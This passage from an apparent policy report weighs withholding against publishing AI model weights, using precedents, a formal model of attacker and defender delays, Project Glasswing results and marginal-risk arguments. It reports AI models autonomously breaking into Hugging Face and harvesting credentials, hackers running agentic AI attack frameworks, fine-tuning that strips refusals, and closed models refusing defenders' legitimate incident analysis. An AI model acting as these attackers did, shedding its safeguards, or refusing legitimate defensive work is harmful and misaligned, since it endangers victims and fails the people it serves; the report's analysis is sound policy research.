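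These forecasts call for caution, since experts have recently underestimated Chinese developers. Kimi K3 appeared about six months before many observers, including Amodei, had expected a Chinese model of that standard, according to Fortune (2026). The lag of open-weight models also depends on the leading developer, not the one with the worst shortage. Triolo notes that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than their Chinese competitors do. If the rule delays K4 by six months, the public will wait that much longer only if no other developer releases a comparable open-weight model in the meantime.

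### GPT-2, encryption and nuclear weapons

People on both sides of the debate cite earlier attempts to hold back a technology. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is the closest precedent. In February 2019 the company announced the model but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. That August, two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, on which they had spent $50,000. OpenAI released its largest version in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

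This supports the view that withholding delays the spread of a capability by months. But OpenAI had published its method, and two students could afford the computing. Today only a handful of companies could repeat a frontier training run, and the leading ones no longer publish their methods. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode doesn't show how much a six-month delay would have helped if the danger had been real.

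Strong encryption is the favourite example of people who think control is hopeless. Until the 1990s the United States treated it as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which was legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Secrecy hadn't contained the underlying ideas for long either. A British intelligence agency discovered one of the main methods in 1973 and kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977.

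Encryption software is a good comparison for published weights, since both are files that anyone can copy, but a poor one for withheld weights. One good programmer with an ordinary computer could write an encryption program, and nobody can train a frontier model that way. Even for encryption, the export controls had some effect. American companies sold weakened versions of their software abroad for years, so ordinary foreign customers often lacked strong encryption, though determined users had it throughout. In 1997 a student broke a message protected at the permitted strength in three and a half hours.

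Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The main reason was that most countries lacked enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large and conspicuous plants to make. Secrecy about the design mattered less. Soviet spies stole American designs during the war, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from public information, and they produced a credible design.

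This is the best precedent for chip controls because it shows that restricting one scarce physical ingredient can work for decades after the knowledge has spread. It doesn't support publishing weights, because the Soviet Union still had to build a bomb after stealing the designs, while a stolen or published model is ready to use. Chips are also a weaker bottleneck than plutonium. Companies sell millions of them for ordinary purposes, and better training methods keep reducing the number a developer needs, whereas a bomb's need for plutonium cannot shrink in the same way. Most countries also agreed by treaty to inspections of their nuclear plants. China has accepted nothing similar for its data centres, so the chip controls depend on the United States and the countries willing to cooperate with it.

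## What can a delay achieve, and for whom?

Each of these routes takes time, so withholding weights delays the spread of a capability. At the least, this prevents the attacks that would have happened in the meantime. The delay does more lasting good if defenders use it, for instance to fix the software flaws that the model could help attackers find. But a spy agency that can steal a model or train its own may wait only a few months for the capability, while a hospital with two IT staff may wait much longer.

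*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model around this difference. The formulas apply to any dangerous capability, but the numbers differ for each. A browser company can fix a flaw in days or weeks, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years, so cyberattacks and biological weapons need separate calculations.

### Who waits longest

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes by every available route. Opportunistic attackers will misuse a model if it is cheap and easy to get, but have few other ways to get one. Defenders are the many organisations and individuals who protect systems, often on small budgets.

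Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate. If the sophisticated attackers' rate is s per year, they wait 1/s years on average, and the rates of separate routes add up. Suppose stealing an equivalent model would take them two years on average (a rate of 0.5), and getting one from a foreign developer would take one year (a rate of 1). Their combined rate is 1.5, so they wait eight months on average. Blocking the theft completely would lengthen the average wait only to a year.

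Access counts for less the later it comes, at a discount rate of r per year. Immediate and permanent access is worth 1/r, and access after a random wait is worth

s / (r(s + r))

Withholding therefore leaves sophisticated attackers with a share s/(s + r) of the access that publication would give them. The defenders' share is d/(d + r), where d is their own rate. In Commey's main example, r is 0.35, attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. The attackers keep 73 per cent of their access and the defenders 67 per cent. If the attackers waited only six months on average, they would keep 85 per cent. Whenever s is greater than d, defenders lose a larger share of their access than sophisticated attackers do, which Commey calls access inversion.

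The result leaves out opportunistic attackers. One year after the developer finishes the model, publishing the weights would raise sophisticated attackers' chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and defenders' chance by 50. For opportunistic attackers with no other way to get it, the increase would be nearly 100 points, so withholding works best against them.

Two of the assumptions exaggerate the inversion. Commey counts the defenders' protection under controlled access only from the day they find a substitute. That assumption fits a model offered to a few dozen organisations, but a closed model that any company can subscribe to reaches many defenders on launch day. Commey acknowledges that the result can go the other way, since publication would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders if defenders needed eight months and attackers five years.

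The model also treats each group's wait as independent of the others'. But when another developer publishes equivalent weights, the wait ends for all three groups at once. Inversion is therefore mainly a problem when attackers get substitutes through theft, distillation or their own training. It is less of a problem in the rival-state objection's scenario, where everyone is waiting for the same download.

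### When publishing does better than control

Faster substitution by attackers makes withholding less useful. Commey works out how fast it has to be before publishing becomes the better policy.

Imagine first that sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute. Publishing would then have a net cost, made up of the harm from all the attackers it equips and the losses from being unable to recall the model, minus the benefits to defenders and everyone else. Let θ be this net cost as a share of the harm that sophisticated attackers would do with immediate and permanent access. In reality they will do a share s/(s + r) of that harm even if the developer withholds the weights. Publishing is better once this share exceeds θ, which happens when s is greater than

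rθ / (1 − θ)

With r at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, the threshold is an average wait of almost three years, so publishing is better if attackers would find a substitute sooner. If θ is 0.85 instead, publishing is better only if they would need less than six months on average.

If θ is 1 or more, there is no threshold, and control is better however fast the attackers are. This is the case if publishing has no benefits to weigh against the harm from sophisticated attackers. The fact that attackers will soon have the capability anyway therefore cannot justify publication unless publishing also does some good. If the benefits are large enough to make θ negative, publishing is better even when attackers could not get the capability otherwise.

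### The chance of a head start

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This creates a defender head start, a period in which defenders can use a capability before attackers have it or a substitute. Defenders benefit only if they finish putting protection in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of m per year and the window lasts t years, the probability that they succeed is

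P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The first factor is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit, and the second allows for the race ending at publication. Commey's main example sets m at 2.5, which means that defenders take just under five months on average. The probabilities are then:

| Length of window | Attackers need six months on average (s = 2) | Attackers need three months on average (s = 4) |
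|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 year | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| No limit | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Extending the window beyond six months adds little, because by then one side has usually won. Faster deployment helps much more. If defenders took half as long, the figures for a one-year window would rise to 0.71 and 0.56. When there are many separate fixes, P is also the share that defenders can expect to finish in time, so 0.55 can mean finishing about 55% of the fixes rather than having a 55% chance of finishing them all.

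The formula probably understates the head start against attackers who have to train their own model. It assumes they are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later week. That is reasonable for theft but not for training, which takes months. If attackers always took exactly six months, defenders would win 71 per cent of the time.

### Comparing four policies

Commey compares controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions. He adds up each policy's benefits, harms and the lasting disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights, and assumes that a large gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities does disproportionate harm. The first column of figures shows each policy's score in the main example, where higher is better and the units are arbitrary. The second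 shows the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which the policy came first.

| Policy | Score in main example | Share of combinations won |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose all the inputs to illustrate how the model behaves and did not estimate any of them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. They also depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7 per cent of the combinations when the ranges are narrower and in 32.3 per cent when they are wider, which is almost as many as publication with safeguards.

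The rival-state objection concentrates on how soon a capable attacker will have a substitute, but in this model the number of less capable attackers matters more. Controlled access wins 2.5 per cent of the time under the lowest quarter of assumptions about opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent under the highest. Its share falls only from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent between the slowest and fastest quarters of assumptions about sophisticated attackers.

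Commey may be too optimistic about safeguards on published weights. The main example assumes that they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse because casual users will not bother to remove them, but those users can download a version from which somebody else has already removed them. If safeguards deter less misuse, both publication with safeguards and the defender-first window do worse, because the window also ends in publication.

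Defenders may also be slow to use what they download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, which few small organisations have. When Commey accounts for the delay between downloading a model and using it effectively, publishing immediately with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders get the model working sooner than sophisticated attackers do.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

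Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a real trial of a defender head start. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the first results, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

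Companies that own their code used the head start well. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, though it may also have looked harder this time.

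Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, were slow to fix even serious flaws. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of the 530 that Anthropic reported. Anthropic noted that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that they fix some flaws without announcing it. But it admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

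The backlog remained when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records almost five months into the programme. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, had reported about 2,300 of them to maintainers, and listed 202 as fixed. Its dashboard showed 421 fixes, a difference Garrity could not explain. Many findings also turned out to be less serious than they first seemed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic.

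In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier found "something fishy" in how few flaws had been fixed. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust results it would not publish in detail. Anthropic has a good reason to keep a flaw secret until somebody fixes it, but that secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how much the head start is achieving.

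These results suggest very different values of m for different defenders. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to fix on average. At that speed, defenders would have a 93 per cent chance of beating attackers who need six months. But that average is hard to reconcile with a list on which most flaws are still open, unless it covers only the flaws that maintainers have fixed. If the slower projects need two years, their chance with a one-year window is 18 per cent.

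Users also have to install a fix before it protects them, and attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. CrowdStrike studied attacks in the first half of 2026 on flaws for which somebody had published a demonstration. ASIS International reports that 88 per cent of the attacks CrowdStrike observed came within 48 hours of the flaw becoming public. A company that installs updates once a month can therefore lose its head start on the day the fix appears.

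Publishing the weights would not obviously have helped with the backlog. Finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and more people with the model would have sent more reports to the same overloaded maintainers. Wider access does help organisations that can fix their own code. In three weeks, business customers of an Anthropic security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker public model, Opus 4.7, through a closed service.

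A small group of partners also leaves most defenders out. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June and predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced cyber tools. The gap in protection is smaller than the gap in access, since everyone who uses Firefox benefits when Mozilla fixes it. In October Anthropic replaced the programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. In Commey's terms, this shortens the defenders' wait without giving attackers the weights, provided that small organisations are approved and criminals aren't.

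### The breach at Hugging Face

A closed model can refuse to help defenders even when they have access to it, as Hugging Face found after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. The models got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

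The investigators had to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The model did in hours what would usually have taken days, and the stolen passwords and keys in the log never left the company.

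This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but it doesn't show that they need the weights of frontier models. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, but it was still good enough to read a log. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Commey suggests that developers could also offer identified emergency teams a mode with fewer restrictions. That would solve the refusal problem, but the victim would still have to send sensitive material to an outside company.

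The attacker's side of the case has little to do with publishing weights. OpenAI's investigation found that the attack came mainly from an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had not published the model's weights or offered it to customers, but this did not protect Hugging Face.

### Attacks with a DeepSeek model

In October 2026 CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese state-backed hacking group had used a DeepSeek model to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) lists foreign ministries, a European president's office and American companies in the defence and nuclear industries among the targets and victims. CrowdStrike estimated that the group compromised about 140 organisations in 11 days, though it had only moderate confidence in some cases. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking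 framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike had confirmed what the hackers did once inside nine of those organisations.

The group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used a free program called ARTEX. It connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. A person still gave the instructions, in Mandarin. Human hackers usually enter up to 40 commands an hour, while CrowdStrike saw ARTEX exceed 1,500. The methods were familiar, but the group could use them against many more targets at once.

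ARTEX's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. At the prices AISI used for its simulated network, that many tokens would cost roughly $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1,200 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. A spy agency attacking a single ministry could easily afford either, but the lower cost makes it more feasible to try attacking thousands of small companies.

The campaign shows that attackers use a model whose weights are public, but it is weaker evidence that publication made the attacks possible. Kapko leaves open whether the group ran DeepSeek's weights itself or used the company's online service. The group also used a second commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), and ARTEX can work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

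Still, hackers seem to prefer models with few restrictions. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes research by TeamT5, a Taiwanese company, which found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. TeamT5's chief analyst said that Western models were highly sought after but took much more effort to misuse. Some groups made that effort, and one used Anthropic's Claude Code inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. Safeguards on closed models therefore sometimes deter some attackers, including some who work for a state.

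TeamT5 had not recorded any attack that used Kimi K3, although K3 was more capable than DeepSeek's models. It thought K3 was too expensive for hackers to run. A published model's capabilities may therefore reach some attackers at release and others only when a cheaper model matches them. If so, withholding a frontier model may delay many attackers for somewhat longer than the lag in test scores. Withholding frontier models would not have prevented Vapor Panda's campaign, because the group did not need one.

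Less skilled attackers are using the same tools. Google's security researchers have seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August, and CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China was probably behind similar attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Both resemble Commey's opportunistic attackers much more than Vapor Panda does. ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October because of this misuse, but copies still circulate.

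### Does wide access to cyber skills favour defenders?

The Microsoft letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use to detect and respond to new threats, and that open models let many separate teams find and fix flaws. CrowdStrike and Hugging Face signed it. So did eight of Glasswing's eleven launch partners, counting Amazon for its cloud division, even though they already had early access to Mythos Preview. Several of them also sell chips or cloud services to people who run open models, so their signatures are not purely a judgement about security.

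Amodei, replying for Anthropic, agreed with much of the letter but not with the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

For cyberattacks, the evidence partly supports each side. Hugging Face's experience supports the letter, because an open model helped when closed ones refused. But the letter's argument that defenders need capable models doesn't establish that the public needs the weights. Most of the fixes described above came from closed models, some of which are available to any business. Where defenders were slow, they lacked people to check and install fixes, and publishing a better model doesn't supply those people.

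Attackers have an advantage while old flaws remain, because they need to find only one way in and defenders have to close all of them. The advantage may later shift to defenders, because developers can use a strong model to remove flaws from new software before release, and installed fixes keep working. A delay of a few months is therefore more valuable in cybersecurity than it sounds. If Mozilla uses that time to fix flaws in Firefox, attackers who later get an equally good model will not find those flaws in an updated browser.

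A delay most helps organisations that own their code and can fix it quickly. For a small company running old software that nobody maintains, a six-month delay may only postpone the attack.

### Why biology is different

Amodei's main example of an advantage for attackers is that viruses could be weaponised with common materials. Judging even by Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines, he thinks defence would take several years at best. He presents this as a concern that should be tested, and we can't use the record of cyberattacks to determine whether he is right.

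If he is right, a head start is much less useful in biology. Suppose defenders need three years on average to develop and distribute a countermeasure, and attackers need six months to find a substitute. Under the formula, defenders have a 13 per cent chance of finishing first with a one-year window, and 14 per cent with no limit on the window. Unlike software companies, they also may not know which virus to prepare for. Some measures, such as stricter checks on orders of synthetic DNA, are quicker, but they would help less against an attack that needs only common materials.

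The case for withholding a model with dangerous biological skills therefore depends mostly on keeping it from people without biological training. A state with its own weapons programme may lose little without the model, since it can train its own biologists. Someone without that training would have to wait until a developer published an equivalent model. In Commey's comparison, controlled access does best when such people could do severe harm with the model and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

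Withholding weights is also likely to hinder defenders less in biology than in software security. Millions of organisations run software they must protect, and thousands of programmers can each fix a different part of it. Far fewer laboratories and companies develop vaccines or drugs, so an AI developer could check who they are and give them access to a closed model. Tests of the kind Amodei wants could measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but not how many people would try or how long a countermeasure would take to reach the public.

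## Is a release harmless if a similar model is already available?

How much a model would help someone make a weapon depends partly on the help that person can already get. If an equally capable model is free to download, the marginal risk of publishing a second one (the risk it adds) may be close to zero, even if both are dangerous. Several leading developers now reason this way, as OpenAI did when it published gpt-oss in August 2025.

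### Where the idea comes from

The idea became prominent through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who thought researchers disagreed about open models partly because they were making different comparisons. An open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so could the internet. They proposed that anyone who warns of a misuse should answer six questions:

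1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How large is the risk without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. What do open models add to the risk?
5. How easily could new defences deal with the addition?
6. What assumptions does the answer depend on?

Only one of the seven earlier studies they reviewed covered all six. In their own two worked examples, they judged that open models added little risk in the automatic detection of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too, but considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no skill produce them on a phone or laptop. Marginal risk can therefore be large even when a model only makes an existing misuse easier.

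The finding about software flaws applies to early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved, and some open-weight models can now build complete exploits. They also warned that their questions were not enough to decide whether to release a model, because the questions don't cover the benefits of release or unforeseen dangers.

The US government took up the idea the same year in a report by NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. The report called for monitoring open-weight models but not for mandatory restrictions. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater for open weights than for closed models, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater for future models than for those already published. One aim was to avoid stricter rules for open models than for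 other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But NTIA cautioned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. It also noted that most research covers models that are already out, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

Marginal risk is now a standard part of the debate. Zhang calls it central to many risk analyses, and Tse and colleagues use it in their framework to decide how much testing an open-weight model needs. They recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for a release that exceeds the best closed models, and only light checks for one that falls well below them.

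### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models. The researchers acted as an attacker with skilled staff and at least $1 million worth of computing, who could train the model further but could not train one like it from scratch. They rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They also trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

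On long questions about creating a biological threat, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model scored above 20 per cent, OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The biology version scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and on that one it scored a point higher. The hacking version did no better than o3 on any test, and neither model got through any of five simulated networks without hints. Extra training helped little with hacking because the model failed mainly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

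The comparison with other open-weight models covered only biology, and the results were closer. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored nearly as well on most tests. It was clearly ahead on one test, in which models must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure that an expert has written from experience. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

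OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions behind the release decision, only one of which concerned what other open models could already do. The first was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI concluded that it would not.

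That second answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, and outside testers at the non-profit SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Then Alibaba and Moonshot published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found to be competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The same weights therefore posed a smaller marginal risk in August than they would have in June.

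The comparison also had flaws that could bias its result in either direction. OpenAI did not give the other open models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But a real attacker might have better training data and tools than OpenAI used. For the biology tests, OpenAI also used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the closed model. No outsider could use that version, so this comparison probably understates what publishing weights adds. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the methods, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

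The tests help explain why filtering seemed to do so little for gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in the model's training data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Clauses about competitors

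Companies also use this reasoning to decide how strongly to protect their closed models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) looked at the safety frameworks (published policies on dangerous capabilities) of 13 developers. As of October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication.

| Developer | Position in October 2025 |
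|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | May lower safeguards if a competitor passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
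| Microsoft | Considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers whether a model helps materially more than public research or existing tools |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the competitor's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

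Anthropic's clause has become broader. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and required consultation with the government. The version in the table dates from October 2024. Anthropic argues that the added risk would be small when the clause applies, and says it would also press for American regulation. Google DeepMind, by contrast, removed a line in September 2025 that had made its own precautions depend more generally on what others did.

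A company can use such a clause properly only if it knows how capable the competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold, and a competitor's closed model is harder to assess. Open weights are easier to assess because anyone can test them directly. If a company relaxes the safeguards on a closed model by mistake, it can at least restore them.

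### When an existing model is a real substitute

The reasoning is sound if the existing model is as good for the particular misuse and as easy to use. If two developers publish equally capable models of the same size a week apart, someone planning an attack gains very little from the second.

Overall scores are a poor guide to whether an available model is similar enough to make a release harmless. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but was far behind at hacking, so publishing GPT-5.5's weights would have given attackers considerable hacking ability that they could not get from V4 Pro.

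Ease of use is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss. The larger version has 117 billion weights and fits on a single high-end chip, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. A model that performs about as well as R1 but is much easier to run gives more people the same capability, as the open image models did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only test scores and that ease of use might matter too.

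A closed model is a worse substitute for published weights than another open model. How much worse depends on how well its safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work. A model that another developer or a rival state is expected to publish is not a substitute until it appears. Before then, the release adds whatever harm attackers can do with the weights.

### How small additions accumulate

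Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it raises the risk of some misuse by no more than 5 per cent over the models already available. If each release adds the full 5 per cent, the risk after n releases is 1.05ⁿ times its original level. After fifteen releases it has more than doubled, even though each release stayed within the limit.

The rule also eventually allows models it would once have stopped. A model that raises the risk by 20 per cent fails the test today. Once other developers have published three models that each add 5 per cent, the same model adds less than 4 per cent and passes.

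Bengio and colleagues warn that increases in risk can compound in this way even when each release looks acceptable. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called this a "boiling frog" scenario that could lead developers to release an unacceptably dangerous technology without meaning to. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about gpt-oss and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. Some of their tests had margins of error several percentage points wide, so a real increase of two or three points could go unnoticed.

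Frontier models can become much more capable in a year. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues rated every model they had evaluated meaningfully below High for hacking. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra would reach "Critical", the level above High. Astra was not open-weight, but open-weight models have been following closed ones by months. If developers keep judging each release against the last, open-weight models could reach High without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

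Developers can also justify their releases by pointing to each other. Suppose two developers have models that would make the same new attack possible, and neither has published. If each expects the other to publish, each can claim that its own release adds no risk, and both publish. Each is right about its marginal risk, but the attack would have remained impossible if both had held back. NTIA avoids part of this problem by comparing future models with weights that are already public. Anthropic's clause does not avoid it, since it can apply before the competitor has crossed the threshold. Williams and colleagues fear that one company's lapse could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once. Harms such as bad health advice would then grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, even if no model became more capable.

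Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. An attacker might send the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a closed model and give the openly malicious parts to a weaker model without safeguards. This danger can be missed when two models have similar average scores. Suppose a task has two steps, and model A succeeds at the first 80 per cent of the time and at the second 40 per cent. Model B's success rates are the reverse. Either model alone completes the task 32 per cent of the time, so B seems to add nothing once A is public. But someone who uses A for the first step and B for the second succeeds 64 per cent of the time.

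A developer can reduce this problem by comparing models on each skill separately, as OpenAI did. Its gpt-oss was clearly ahead only at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so that is where it was most likely to add to what the other open models could already do. All the models still did worse at this than a good human expert.

### Could any release meet a stricter standard?

People who defend judging releases by marginal risk reply that no release could meet the alternative standard. Any capable model adds some risk, as do textbooks and search engines, so a regulator that allowed no risk would have to forbid them all. GitHub told NTIA that evidence about open models should take account of what closed models, books and internet searches already provide. Absolute risk is also harder to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely they are. Williams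 and colleagues accept this, although they criticise the competitor clauses.

This is a good reply to a demand for zero risk, but a fixed limit can be higher than zero. OpenAI's High threshold is such a limit, and gpt-oss stayed below it. Developers could also keep measuring risk from a fixed date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts this approach with marginal assessment. In the example above, a limit of 20 per cent over the original risk would allow three releases that each add 5 per cent, but not a fourth.

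Comparing a new product with existing ones does not have to lower standards. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard gets stricter as safety improves. If a company instead compares itself with its least careful competitor, its standard will loosen.

Tse and colleagues combine fixed and relative standards. They propose that developers suspend a release that crosses certain red lines, and periodically review whether cumulative progress has changed the threshold. The reviews matter because the proposal applies lighter checks to models well below the closed frontier, which keeps rising. A model that qualifies for light checks in late 2026 could be more capable than anything OpenAI tested in August 2025.

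A fixed limit does the most good before anyone has published a model that exceeds it. After that, the limit may stop a developer whose model is no more dangerous than one already in circulation, which deprives users of some benefit and protects hardly anyone. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to every developer capable of publishing such a model.

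## What changes if a rival state reaches the frontier first?

American law could not impose such a limit on a laboratory in Beijing. Chinese models were still six to seven months behind the best American ones in October 2026, but the order could change. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei in January called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. If a Chinese developer took the lead, whether American developers should keep withholding their weights would depend on what that developer did with its own model.

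### Four cases

| The rival | What withholding at home still denies, and to whom | Main cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Leads and publishes | Very little, to anyone | Users and influence go to the rival |
| Leads and keeps its model secret | Nothing to the rival state, but the whole capability to criminals, untrained people and most other governments | Defenders may lack a tool as good as the rival state's |
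| Leads and sells access only | Private, unmonitored use, to people who don't want a Chinese company to see their requests | Foreign customers come to depend on the rival's service |
| Trails closely and publishes | The newest abilities, to misusers for about the length of the lag, and to the rival's companies and armed forces | People who want to run a model themselves choose the rival's |

If the rival led and published its weights, an American developer that withheld a weaker model would protect almost nobody, because a misuser could download the better one. Withholding might still help if the American model were better at hacking despite being behind overall, or if it were small enough for people who can't run a huge Chinese model. But publishing would also give away the rival's lead, since American companies could download the weights the same day and train them further, and American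 defenders could use them.

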